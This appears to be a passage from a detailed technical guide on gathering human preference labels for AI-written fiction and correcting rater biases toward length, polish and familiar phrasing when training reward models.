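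The total also gives every question the same weight. Suppose the rescue passes nine questions and the logbook seven. A reader might still prefer the logbook for the moment when the wife's absence becomes clear, but that moment adds only one pass, for hidden meaning. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge other biases. Their panel came from Western literary fiction, and the questions may penalise a story that keeps to one viewpoint or works skilfully within a traditional form. The questions on endings and on emotional balance each came from a single expert.

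Expert scoring took about 30 minutes and cost about $20 per story, but the developer can use each score in several comparisons. Scoring four stories written for one prompt costs $80 per expert and yields six pairs, or about $13 a pair.

The researchers also asked the three language models to answer the questions, hoping to replace the experts. The agreement between these 2023 models and the experts' majority answers was close to zero, with an average kappa of 0.02 for GPT-3.5, 0.04 for GPT-4 and −0.01 for Claude. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* tested a later OpenAI model, o3, on pairs drawn from the same 48 stories, and o3 picked the experts' preferred story in 85.4% of them. This doesn't show that o3 could apply the rubric, because choosing between two stories is easier than answering 14 questions about each, especially when one of them is from the *New Yorker*. But the 2023 result is no longer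 good evidence that language models can't judge fiction.

### Editing the text instead

An edit shows where a writer thinks a text goes wrong. The largest collection of edits described here is LAMP (Language model Authored, Manually Polished), which Chakrabarty and colleagues created for *Can AI writing be salvaged?*. They took paragraphs from published work, mostly *New Yorker* fiction, and had GPT-4o turn each one into a writing prompt. One prompt was for a paragraph about what a woman called Becky does when she is too keyed up to be hungry. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B then wrote paragraphs averaging 205 words, with instructions to avoid clichés and ornamental language.

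The researchers first gave eight writers with MFA training 25 paragraphs each to find out what they would change. The writers highlighted phrases, rewrote them and named each fault in their own words. They made roughly 1,600 edits and used 50 different labels. The researchers merged these into seven faults, keeping only those that at least four writers had identified. The examples in the table are invented.

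| Fault | Example from a bad lighthouse story |
|---|---|
| Cliché | The silence was deafening. |
| Unnecessary exposition | He put the second cup back, because he missed his wife. |
| Purple prose | The lamp poured its molten, ancient sorrow over the velvet sea. |
| Poor sentence structure | He climbed the stairs, the wind was rising, the log needed writing. |
| Lack of specific detail | He did his usual jobs and felt strange. |
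| Awkward wording | The rain seemed to be landing on the glass. |
| Inconsistent tense | He lit the lamp and writes the date. |

For the main collection, 18 writers edited the paragraphs, tagged each change with one of the seven faults, and scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing. They made 8,035 edits, about eight per paragraph. Awkward wording accounted for 28%, poor sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary exposition for 18% and clichés for 17%. The writers used the "Other" category only ten times, which suggests the list covers most faults in a sentence or phrase. But they had little opportunity to report larger ones, because they had to highlight a piece of text to object to it.

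The writers often disagreed about what to change. When three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs, the passages they marked overlapped by about 57%, but by only 23% when the fault also had to match. For example, all three objected to a phrase comparing numbers to an unsolvable riddle, but one reduced it to a plain statement, another replaced it with a new image and the third deleted it. Each edit shows that the writer thought the new version was better than the draft, but the edits don't show which solution is best.

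### From an edit to a label

Suppose a model writes this for the lighthouse prompt:

> The keeper set out two cups, then put one back. The weight of her absence hung in the air, a constant reminder of all he had lost. He wrote up the log.

An editor changes it to:

> The keeper set out two cups, then put one back. He wrote in the log: wind north-west, oil low.

The editor has cut a sentence that explains the cups and added detail to the log. The developer labels the edited version as preferred, without asking anyone to compare the two. If the editor also scored the draft 4 and the revision 7, this one edit can produce four training examples:

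| What the reward model reads | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Text 1: draft. Text 2: edited version. | 2 |
| Text 1: edited version. Text 2: draft. | 1 |
| Draft alone | 4 |
| Edited version alone | 7 |

Showing each pair in both orders keeps the reward model from learning that the better text always comes second. The original LAMP paper reports 1,057 edited paragraphs, while *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* uses 1,282 before-and-after pairs. The latter uses 1,000 of these for training, which yield 2,000 comparisons and 2,000 scores, and the other 282 for validation and testing. The scores need adjusting before use because writers use the scale so differently. One editor's median score for the unedited drafts was 7, and another's was 2.

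The label is correct only if the edit improved the text. To test whether it did, Chakrabarty and colleagues had 12 of the writers rank an original draft, a writer's edit and a language model's edit of the same paragraph, without telling them which was which. Nobody ranked a paragraph they had edited. Across 600 rankings, the writer's edit came first 65% of the time and the draft came last 60% of the time. The writers' edits therefore usually improved the text, at least by the standards of writers with similar training, but some of the labels are probably wrong.

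Edits are also fairly cheap. The writers received $100 for editing 25 paragraphs, which took about three hours, or $4 and about seven minutes per pair. At Mercor's minimum rate for writers, the same seven minutes would cost about $9. However, some editors said that correcting the same faults over and over made them feel robotic, and a bored editor may start to miss things.

### What an edit can't teach

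The draft and the edited version almost always tell the same story. Among the LAMP edits that did more than delete text, about 70% kept roughly the same meaning. A reward model trained on such pairs therefore learns little about whether a wife in the story should have left, or whether the story should end a page earlier. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that editing single paragraphs misses problems of structure and theme.

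A few edits do change the content. One writer replaced a vague phrase about unsaid words with the fact that a woman hadn't told her family her boyfriend was black, which gives the scene a new conflict. But editors still have to start from the model's situation and characters, and an editor who thinks the whole idea is dull can't fix it by changing phrases.

A developer could combine the two methods by asking a writer to choose between two stories and then edit the winner. This would give the developer a comparison of plots from the choice and a comparison of sentences from the edit. If the edited winner beats the original winner, and the original winner beats the loser, the developer can infer that the edited version also beats the loser, so one reading of the stories gives three pairs.

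### How much of a preference can criteria capture?

If written criteria could capture everything readers respond to, a developer could write a good rubric and stop collecting choices. Spangher and colleagues, in a preprint from October 2026, tested this idea on 2.8 million texts and 317 million recorded judgements in seven fields, from mathematics to fiction. They compared three ways of predicting which texts people had favoured:

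- Computer programs measured features such as paragraph length or the density of verbs.
- Written criteria covered qualities that programs can't easily measure, such as whether the rhythm holds when a story is read aloud. A language model scored each text on them, and the researchers combined these scores with the programs' results.
- A model trained directly on the texts and the recorded preferences could use any pattern it found, as well as the scores on the criteria.

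To test the criteria fairly, the researchers used four automated methods to search for ones that predicted people's preferences. They then refined the wording and estimated how much any undiscovered criteria could add. They also tried to remove irrelevant clues, such as the time of day when someone posted a story.

They measured success by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen favoured text above a randomly chosen other one. Guessing gives 0.5. For votes on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts, eight criteria reached 0.607 and 144 reached 0.665. The researchers estimated that an unlimited search would reach only 0.668. The model trained on the votes reached 0.792. The share of the predictable preference that the criteria captured is therefore

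(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.57, or 57%

The remaining 43% is the top of the researchers' range for this forum, and their lowest estimate is 34%. For "best of" lists, which editors or other experts compile, they found no gap. The gap is measured only against what the trained model could learn, so a gap of zero doesn't mean that the criteria fully explain an editor's choice. It also may not mean that expert taste is easier to put into words than popular taste, since across the seven fields experts' selections were often harder than votes for both kinds of model to predict.

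The gap affects which story wins. On r/WritingPrompts, the trained model matched the community's favourite 6.1 percentage points more often than the criteria did, though the uncertainty is large (95% interval 1.3 to 10.7 points).

Spangher and colleagues then had three language models generate 18 responses to each prompt and added human-written ones. The response the trained model ranked highest averaged about the 70th percentile on the criteria, while the response that scored highest on the criteria averaged only about the 60th percentile in the trained model's ranking. The researchers conclude that selecting for stated criteria loses unstated preferences, while selecting with the trained model loses less of what the criteria measure. Fiction scored higher on the criteria if it had rising tension, a payoff and dialogue. The trained model gave higher scores to rhythm, ambiguity, voice and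 meaning beneath the surface. A developer using the criteria alone would probably choose the rescue over the logbook.

This experiment is suggestive, but the researchers didn't ask people which generated stories they preferred. The difference between the 70th and 60th percentiles is modest. Some of it follows from the design, because the trained model had access to the scores on the criteria, while the criteria couldn't reflect what the trained model had learned. The researchers also didn't train a language model on either reward, so they haven't shown how large the loss would become.

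Qualities that haven't been stated may still be possible to state. When two people read texts that the trained model had rated much higher than a judge using the criteria had, they often named clear writing, a twist or a new idea. Those qualities are easy to name, but a language model may not recognise them reliably from a description. The researchers estimated that a better judge would close little of the gap, but they didn't test expert writers applying the same criteria.

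The data also differ from hired raters' labels because they consist of existing votes, awards and editors' picks. A Reddit story may win votes because many people saw it, despite the attempts to remove such effects, and a voter may never have read the alternatives, whereas a paid rater reads both texts before choosing. The 34% to 43% gap therefore can't be applied directly to expert labels, but it is a good reason to record an overall choice as well as any rubric scores. The developer can then use the scores to investigate the choices without overriding them with the total score.

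### An instruction sheet for comparing two stories

The sheet below is for trained writers comparing two complete stories of up to 2,000 words. The developer should hide the source of each story and randomise which one appears first.

| Line on the sheet | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| "Read the request and both stories to the end before choosing. We pay by the hour, for up to 30 minutes a pair." | This removes the incentive to skim. |
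| "Which is the better piece of fiction as a whole? Use your own standards as a writer." | A question that defines quality as fluency invites answers about fluency. A project recording popular taste should instead ask lay readers which story they enjoyed more. |
| "Do not count length for or against a story." | The LAMP ranking task had a similar line. It may not be enough, so the developer should still check whether longer stories win more often. |
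| "Do not try to guess whether a person or a machine wrote either story." | This discourages writers from penalising a story just for sounding like AI. |
| "Tick a box if a story breaks a specific requirement in the request. Then judge the writing as if it had not." | This keeps obedience to the prompt separate from literary quality. |
| "Choose A or B, then mark the difference as slight or clear." | A bare label treats a narrow preference and a strong one alike. |
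| "Tick 'both poor' if you would reject both stories." | The winner of a bad pair isn't a good model to imitate. The developer can leave the pair out or send the winner to an editor. |
| "After some choices, we will ask you to quote the words that influenced you most and explain why in a sentence or two. You cannot then change your choice." | Reasons help to reveal careless reading. Asking afterwards, and only sometimes, gives raters less incentive to choose whichever story is easier to defend. |
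| "If you cannot explain a choice, write 'can't say'. We will still count it." | Discarding unexplained choices would remove the preferences that written criteria are most likely to miss. |
| "After one pair in five, we will ask you to rewrite up to three sentences in the story you chose." | This adds pairs that isolate faults in the prose, without the cost of editing every story. |
| "Stop after two hours, or sooner if the stories start to blur together." | Repetitive work may make raters less attentive. |

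## Finding and removing the effects of length and polish

The instruction sheet tells raters not to count length for or against a story. They may try to follow this and still fail, because a longer or smoother text can seem better without their noticing why. A developer therefore has to check the labels for these effects. The effect of length is easier to find because a program can count words, while finding the effect of polish usually takes an experiment.

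### Why longer and smoother texts win

Longer texts look as if they took more work, and people who find quality hard to judge often treat apparent effort as a sign of quality. This habit is easy to change. *Of great art and untalented artists* (2008) found that how people used information about effort depended partly on whether the researchers had first suggested that good art takes effort or that it takes talent. Instructions that praise "well-developed" stories might therefore encourage raters to reward length.

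A longer text can also cover more of the prompt. If a prompt asks for a lighthouse, a storm and a lost letter, a 200-word story may have room for only two of them. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six language models graded answers against written criteria. Within a single question, longer answers usually scored higher, with a median rank correlation between length and score of at least 0.60 for every judge. But when one model wrote answers of about 520 characters and another about 230, their average scores were almost the same (0.875 and 0.868). The longer answers to a question scored well because they met more of the criteria, and length alone did not raise scores.

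Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004), in *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, propose that people like things more when they find them easier to take in, which would fit lay judges' stated liking for text that flows. But this preference for ease could count against longer pieces, since a hurried rater has little reason to want another 400 words, so a developer should test for length and polish separately.

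### Length, tone and formatting in general answers

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three sets of preference pairs. The longer answer won in 55.7% of pairs labelled by human raters, 59.6% of pairs labelled by votes on a technical forum, and 63.1% of pairs with automatically generated labels.

Raters preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of pairs, but the scores of the reward model trained on those pairs had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Training a language model on these scores increased its average answer from 100 tokens to 230, and only 2% of the increase in reward came from anything other than length. Reward models seem to exaggerate a small preference for longer answers because length is easy to learn. On most pairs, the models had little confidence in either answer. Their strongest predictions, including the wrong ones, tended to favour the longer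 answer.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On the human-labelled questions, answers from the model trained this way beat those from the original model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training. The judges were language models, which may have their own length bias. However, the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of the time, so extra length alone can't explain the result.

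An assertive tone can make mistakes harder to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make models write cautiously or assertively in texts such as news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers. Crowdworkers marked the texts they thought had factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample.

| Tone | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
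|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious texts, but less than a tenth as many in assertive ones. The sample was small and the researchers were testing their own hypothesis, so the exact rates are uncertain. Hosking and colleagues also found that quality ratings rose with length until repetition became a problem. A story has few facts to check, but a confident narrator might likewise distract readers from a contradiction in the plot.

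Public votes also favor longer answers. On LMArena, originally Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site uses a Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into a ranking. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group behind the site, added length and three kinds of formatting to the calculation. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If LMSYS scaled these features by their standard deviations, as is usual, a length advantage of one standard deviation would raise a 50% chance of winning to about 56%. Correcting for length and formatting moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

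LMArena later added emoji and emotional tone to the list of features, as its *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* explains. A competing ranking, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), also corrects for how long an answer takes to load.

Formatting had little effect on LMArena's votes once length was accounted for, but a reward model can still learn a strong preference for it. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added false labels to a set of about 71,600 pairs. In 0.7% of the training pairs, the label favoured a bold version of an otherwise identical answer, and in another 1.4% it favoured a version laid out as a list. Because the texts in these pairs differed only in formatting, the reward model could learn nothing else from their labels. It then preferred bold answers 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time.

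Stories rarely need headings or bullet points, so a developer can simply strip the formatting before raters see the texts.

### What is known about stories

LMArena has a creative writing category, but its votes are only a rough guide to taste in fiction. According to LMArena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights*, the category includes stories, poems and lyrics, but also jokes, explanations of memes and some philosophical questions. In a test, the language model that sorts the prompts found 96.6% of those another model had labelled creative, but a third of the prompts it chose did not have that label. LMArena ranks each category by applying its usual method to the votes in that category, but LMSYS's length coefficient of 0.249 comes from prompts of every kind, so it doesn't measure the effect of length on votes for stories.

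Direct evidence on stories is mixed. *LitBench* (2025) collected pairs of stories from Reddit and found that the more popular story was the longer one in 65.25% of them, a higher share than in any of Singhal and colleagues' datasets. But popularity here meant upvotes on a public forum, where more committed writers may produce stories that are both longer and better.

In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), creativity scores rose only slightly with word count, with a rank correlation of 0.18. Before comparing groups of stories, the researchers removed the part of each score that length predicted. The link was stronger in *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis*, which reports a correlation of 0.41 between word count and creativity ratings for very short ideas, such as new uses for a box or a rope. A few extra words can turn a bare suggestion into a developed one,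 so this result may be weak evidence about stories that are already several hundred words long.

Controlled experiments would be more convincing, and research on school essays offers a possible design. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* used 45 essays, five for each combination of quality (low, medium or high) and length (short, medium or long). Quality had a much larger effect on ratings than length (4.52 standard deviations against 0.94). The length effect did not follow the pattern the researchers expected, so a developer should check whether raters favor longer or shorter writing before correcting for length.

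### Experts and longer texts

Expertise doesn't reliably protect raters from a length effect, at least in law. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to compare legal documents that a language model had written at three levels of quality. The better document was also longer in 99.3% of the original comparisons, so the researchers could not tell whether the lawyers were responding to quality or length.

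To find out, they kept the excellent documents and had the model rewrite the weaker ones at greater length. If an excellent document had 1,000 words and a weaker one had 700, the rewrite had about 1,300. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of these reversed pairs. They had preferred the excellent document in 70.3% of the original pairs, but preferred it in only 43.7% of the pairs where the weaker document was longer.

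Yang and colleagues estimate the effects of length and other differences by assuming that length helped the excellent document in the original pairs and hurt it equally in the reversed pairs. The estimated win rate at equal length is therefore 57%, the midpoint of 70.3% and 43.7%. This implies that length accounts for about 13 points of the original 20-point advantage over chance and other differences account for 7, with a wide 95% interval of 0.7 to 13.2 points for the latter. The rewritten documents may have contained more useful analysis, in which case some of the apparent length bias was sound legal judgement.

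A trained writer may notice padding in a story more easily than a lawyer notices it in a memo, since cutting prose is part of a writer's job. But expert labels on fiction still need to be checked for the effects of length, just like anyone else's.

### Adding length to the Bradley–Terry model

The usual correction adds one term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q(A) − q(B) + γ · (ln L(A) − ln L(B))))

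Here L is the number of words in a story, ln is the natural logarithm, and q is the story's score after allowing for length. The coefficient γ measures how strongly raters favour longer texts. The formula uses the logarithm so that the ratio of the lengths matters rather than their difference, because 400 extra words change a 400-word story far more than a 4,000-word one.

The calculation has four steps:

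1. Count the words in both stories of every pair and take the difference between the logarithms. For 800 and 400 words, it is ln 800 − ln 400, or 0.69.
2. Fit γ and the quality scores together by finding the values that make the raters' actual choices most probable.
3. Set γ to zero and calculate the probabilities again from the quality scores alone.
4. Compare the results with those of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to see which stories or models gained from length.

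Suppose two stories are equally good, but one is 800 words long and the other is 400. If γ is 1, the longer story has a 1 / (1 + e^−0.69), or 67%, chance of beating the shorter one. If γ is 0.5, the chance is 59%, and if γ is 0, it is 50%.

To estimate γ, the developer needs pairs in which length varies for reasons other than the writer's skill. Pairs of stories by the same language model are a reasonable start. Suppose one story is twice as long as the other in each of 900 such pairs. If the longer story wins 600 of them, the odds in its favour are two to one and γ is 1.

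The developer can then use γ to compare models. Suppose model M always writes 800 words and model N always writes 400. The table shows how the correction would change M's results.

| M's observed win rate | M's lead before correction | M's lead after correction | M's corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.41 | 60% |
| 67% | 0.69 | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.41 | −0.29 | 43% |

In the last row, M wins most of the votes but falls behind N once the developer removes the effect of length. The developer could not have estimated γ from comparisons between M and N, because M's stories are always twice as long as N's. Yang and colleagues faced nearly the same problem before they reversed the lengths.

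The formula also assumes that the effect of length grows steadily with the ratio of the lengths. In the original legal comparisons, the lawyers chose the better document 64.0% of the time when the length gap was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest, with slightly higher rates in between. They may have responded to which document was longer rather than to how much longer it was. A developer should plot win rates against length ratios before relying on a single coefficient.

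A reward model needs a safeguard beyond the separate length term in the formula. LMArena gives each language model a single score, but a reward model computes q from the text, so q may still include a preference for length. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes a method called ODIN that trains a reward model to produce separate quality and length scores. The developer discards the length score before training the language model.

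A developer can check whether a correction has worked by testing the reward model on pairs in which raters preferred the shorter text. *BiasReducer* (2026) built such a test from LMArena votes by selecting pairs in which the losing answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and had at least as much formatting. A model that always chose the shorter answer would get a perfect score on this test, so the developer should also use pairs in which the longer text won.

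### When the extra words are worth having

A story may need its length. The lighthouse logbook works because the reader slowly realises that the keeper's wife has gone, which may take thirty entries. A version with eight entries would have to state her absence outright. If raters prefer the full version because the discovery is better, correcting for length with γ will remove some of that merit as if it were bias.

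*Divergent semantic integration (DSI)*, a paper on measuring creativity in stories, suggests that longer stories give writers more room for things like imagery, voice and character development. The researchers are speculating, but a writer would probably struggle to develop three characters in 100 words. LMSYS acknowledges the same problem in its own correction, since something that makes an answer longer may also make it better.

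A developer could also argue that if readers like longer stories, the labels should record that preference. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) notes that AlpacaEval, an automatic test of language models, originally did not correct for length because people showed similar biases. That choice is reasonable for a project that records popular taste, but a reward model may exaggerate the preference, as it did in Singhal and colleagues' experiments, and lead to stories longer than the same readers would want.

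*One Bias After Another* (2026) proposes a narrower goal for mathematics. A reward model may give different scores to answers of different lengths, but extra words should not make it score a wrong answer above a right one. Fiction has no right answers, but a developer can test for something similar by having an editor double the length of each story with material that adds nothing, such as repeated descriptions of the weather. Raters then compare the two versions without knowing which is the original.

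If the padded versions win 55% of the time, the coefficient is 0.29, well below the 1 estimated from ordinary pairs. With only 0.29 removed, model M in the last row of the table would have a 55% win rate and still beat N, whereas removing 1 gives it 43%. The true bias is probably somewhat larger than 0.29, since padding makes a story worse and some raters will have chosen the original for that reason. A developer can at least report results for both coefficients and see which conclusions depend on the choice.

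### Matching lengths before rating

A developer can avoid much of this calculation by showing raters stories of similar length. Yang and colleagues' procedure could work here too. They gave the language model a target word count, rejected drafts more than 5% away from it, and adjusted the request until a draft was close enough. Raters then see no large difference in length, so the developer doesn't have to assume a formula for its effect.

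A fixed length may suit one story better than another. A comic sketch that should end after 300 words becomes tedious at 800, and a rater will blame the story for a problem the developer caused by fixing the length. Pairs matched for length also can't teach a reward model to recognise when a story has gone on too long. A language model trained with that reward model may then drift towards lengths the raters never saw.

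Some projects match lengths after collecting the choices, by discarding pairs until the longer text wins half the time. LitBench did this. The longer text originally won in 65.25% of its pairs, and balancing a dataset with that rate requires discarding at least 30% of the pairs. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) also matched the lengths of its creative writing pairs.

Balancing had uneven results in Singhal and colleagues' experiments:

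| Source of labels | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correlation of score with length, before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Forum votes | 70% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| Automatic labels | 80% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Accuracy fell in all three cases, partly because the reward models could no longer gain accuracy by favouring the longer answer. On the human-labelled pairs, little useful signal remained. On the forum pairs, however, balancing led to a better language model. Its answers were shorter, and the automatic judges preferred them 57% of the time to answers from a model trained the ordinary way.

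*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting for length alone can push a language model towards other features that raters reward, such as flattery or expressed confidence. It also cites research in which balancing for length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. A developer who corrects for length should therefore keep measuring other features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks, which are easy to track.

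For stories, I would be wary of correcting for everything that can be measured.

A comedy should usually be more cheerful than a tragedy, so removing the effect of emotional tone could penalise a story for having a tone that suits its subject.

A sensible compromise is to match the lengths in most pairs to within about 10% and leave them free in the rest. The matched pairs give cleaner evidence about the writing, while the others let the developer estimate γ and help the reward model learn when a story should end.

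### Testing for polish

Polish is harder to correct for than length because no simple count captures it. A developer can count spelling mistakes or measure sentence length, but a passage with none of the usual faults may still be dull, and an odd sentence may be deliberate. A better method is to vary the polish on purpose and see how raters respond.

*Style Over Substance* (2025) used deliberately flawed answers in this way. Judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. A version for fiction could replace the factual errors with a lack of invention. For example, raters might compare these two invented passages, each 23 words long:

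> Evening settled gently over the lighthouse. The keeper gazed out at the endless sea and thought about how much his life had changed.

> Under Weather he wrote her name, crossed it out, then writes fog. There wasnt any fog. He kept looking for it till morning.

In the smooth passage, the lighthouse keeper's thoughts could belong to almost anyone. The rough passage has a tense error and a missing apostrophe, but it shows him falsifying the log to hide his grief and then searching for the fog he made up.

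This comparison shows which passage raters prefer, but not how much polish and invention each contributed. To measure that, the developer also needs a version of the inventive passage with its errors corrected and a version of the empty passage with similar errors added. Raters can then compare polished and rough versions of the same content, and inventive and empty passages with the same polish. The table gives hypothetical results for two groups.

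| Comparison | Lay readers | Trained writers |
|---|---|---|
| Polished version beats rough version of the same content | 75% | 65% |
| Inventive passage beats empty one with the same polish | 70% | 80% |
| Smooth, empty passage beats rough, inventive one | 56% | 32% |

The last row follows from the other two if the effects add up. For lay readers, polish gives the smooth passage a lead of 1.10 and invention gives the other passage a lead of 0.85, so the smooth passage wins by 0.25. For the writers, the leads are 0.62 and 1.39, so the smooth passage loses by 0.77. Both groups like polish, but in this example only the lay readers like it enough to choose the empty passage. If the real choices differ much from the predicted 56% or 32%, raters may be treating roughness differently when the content is good.

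One pair of passages would prove little, since raters might simply dislike the subject. A useful test needs several dozen sets of passages on different subjects, written by several people. Independent editors should confirm that the corrected version keeps the original's inventive elements, because polishing can remove a narrator's voice. No rater should see two versions of the same passage before making a first choice, or they will quickly guess the purpose of the test.

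The developer can also vary reading time by having some raters choose after one quick reading and others read both passages twice. If the smooth passage has a much smaller lead among raters who read twice, ease of reading probably explains part of its success. If its lead is the same in both groups, the raters may prefer that kind of prose.

Polish probably influences trained writers less than it does lay readers, but it still influences them. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's comparison suggests this, but it did not vary polish independently of content, so it can't show how large the difference is. Adding a few of these passage sets to the screening test would let a developer measure the effect of polish on the writers it hires.

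## Finding and reducing the preference for familiar phrases and plots

Familiarity is separate from polish, since both smooth and clumsy passages can surprise the reader or consist entirely of stock phrases. After checking for length and polish, a developer still has to find out whether raters favour stories because they have read similar ones before.

Raters can appear to prefer familiar phrases and plots for several reasons. A romance reader may choose the story in which the couple ends up together because they want that ending, which is a sound judgement about the genre. A rater may prefer "her heart pounded in her chest" to a fresher description of fear because the familiar words take less effort to read. Or a rater may have no particular liking for the familiar, but choose a story about a lighthouse keeper called Elias without knowing that the model has written thousands of others about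 him.

A rater who sees one pair at a time can't detect that a model repeats itself across stories. If both stories feature a character the model often uses, such as Elias, his presence doesn't affect the choice. If only one does, the rater may find him original and choose that story for that reason. Literary training is little help, because the evidence is in stories the rater hasn't read. A writer who has judged hundreds of pairs from one model will probably start to notice the repetition, so the labels may change unintentionally during a project.

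### Estimating typicality bias

Typicality bias is a tendency to prefer more predictable text when quality is equal. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Verbalized Sampling* using base models, which are language models trained to predict existing text but not trained on human preferences. A base model assigns every text a probability, which is higher for ordinary phrasing than for unusual phrasing.

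The researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The researchers calculated the average log probability of each answer's tokens, then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to see whether the difference between the two answers predicted which one raters found more helpful.

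The coefficient for predictability, α, would have been zero if there were no bias. It was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of about 0.07. When two answers differed in predictability by one standard deviation, the more predictable one had about a 59% chance of being preferred.

In four other datasets, the preferred answer was also the more probable one in 54% to 62% of pairs. This evidence is weaker because the researchers could not match those answers for correctness, and GPT-4 supplied the labels for one dataset.

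HelpSteer contains general requests, so 0.57 isn't an estimate for fiction. Two equally correct answers can also differ in clarity, and an improbable answer may just be confusing. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, had this problem when they tried to produce stories that differed only in predictability. They made a small model choose improbable words more often, then scored four pairs of ordinary and altered stories for coherence without knowing which were which. The ordinary stories all scored 5 out of 5, while the altered ones scored 2, 3, 4 and 4. Across these and four other pairs, they preferred the more predictable story six times out of eight. A rater with the same preference might only be choosing the story that made sense.

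To estimate α for fiction, a developer should therefore start with pairs that independent editors consider equally good. The developer should also give the base model the prompt before the story. Without the prompt, the model assigns low probability to the opening words, so short stories seem less predictable merely because they are short.

### How the bias narrows a model's output

Zhang and colleagues treat the reward as the sum of a text's real quality, q, and its predictability:

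r(x, y) = q(x, y) + α · ln π₀(y)

Here π₀(y) is the probability of the text before preference training. The exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies that probability by e^(r/β), where β sets the size of the KL penalty. Substituting the reward into the solution takes three steps:

1. The new probability is proportional to π₀(y) · e^(q/β) · e^(α · ln π₀(y)/β).
2. The last factor is the same as π₀(y)^(α/β).
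3. Combining the two powers of π₀(y) gives π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · e^(q/β).

If two endings are equally good, the quality factor is the same for both, so only the exponent 1 + α/β changes their relative chances. Suppose the lighthouse keeper is rescued in 75% of the untrained model's stories and left alone in the other 25%. If α is twice β, the exponent is 3. The cubes of 0.75 and 0.25 are 0.422 and 0.016, which rescale to 96% and 4%, so training would almost eliminate the lonely ending even if raters barely noticed the difference.

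With no bias, the exponent is 1 and the endings stay at 75% and 25%. A real difference in quality can also outweigh the bias. With β at 0.1, the two endings would come out equally often if raters would choose the lonely ending 58% of the time without their preference for predictable text. Typicality bias therefore matters most when raters see little difference in quality, so developers have a reason to hire raters who are better at seeing such differences.

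The measured value of 0.57 can't be used directly in this formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the total for the whole text. With β at 0.1, using 0.57 would give an exponent of 6.7, but the equivalent exponent for a 400-token story is only about 1.01. Even this has some effect, because small differences per token add up over a story. If one of two equally good stories of that length had an average log-probability 0.1 higher, the bias would multiply its odds by about 1.8. The direction of the bias follows from the argument, but the paper doesn't establish its strength for fiction.

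### Rare wording is seldom creative

If raters favour predictable text, a developer might try rewarding improbable text. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers whether statistically rare wording was good. They recruited the writers through the mailing lists of leading MFA programmes and on Upwork, where they looked for published writers with a master's degree in writing or literature. The writers earned about $100 for ten passages, which took two to three hours.

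The main study used 100 passages of roughly 400 words. Half were from *New Yorker* fiction, and two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, wrote the rest from summaries of those passages. The researchers split each passage at its punctuation marks and highlighted about half of the resulting expressions. Three writers judged whether each highlighted expression made sense on its own, whether it fitted its context, and whether it was novel. An expression counted as creative only if it passed all three tests. Including a smaller batch of passages by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, the study collected 8,618 judgements of 2,783 expressions.

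The researchers measured an expression's rarity by how improbable its sequence of words was, given the trillions of tokens in the open models' training text. An expression one standard deviation rarer had about twice the odds of being judged creative. But writers still judged expressions in the rarest quarter not creative about 91% of the time. For 79% of the distinct expressions in that quarter, no writer who read the expression found it creative.

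Most phrases in good fiction aren't meant to be original, and writers called only about 7% of all the expressions novel. The 91% figure therefore leaves the rarest expressions with an above-average rate of 9%.

Measuring rarity also misses creative uses of plain words. A quarter of the expressions that someone judged creative were less rare than average. One writer praised the phrase "knowing that he wouldn't" for bluntly revealing a character's mind. GPT-5 described a prayer in "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", a phrase that is extremely rare but that the writers found out of place.

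In OLMo-2's passages, the odds that an expression fitted its context fell by about 38% for each standard deviation increase in rarity. The human passages showed no such decline. Rewarding rarity alone would therefore probably produce more expressions that don't fit their context.

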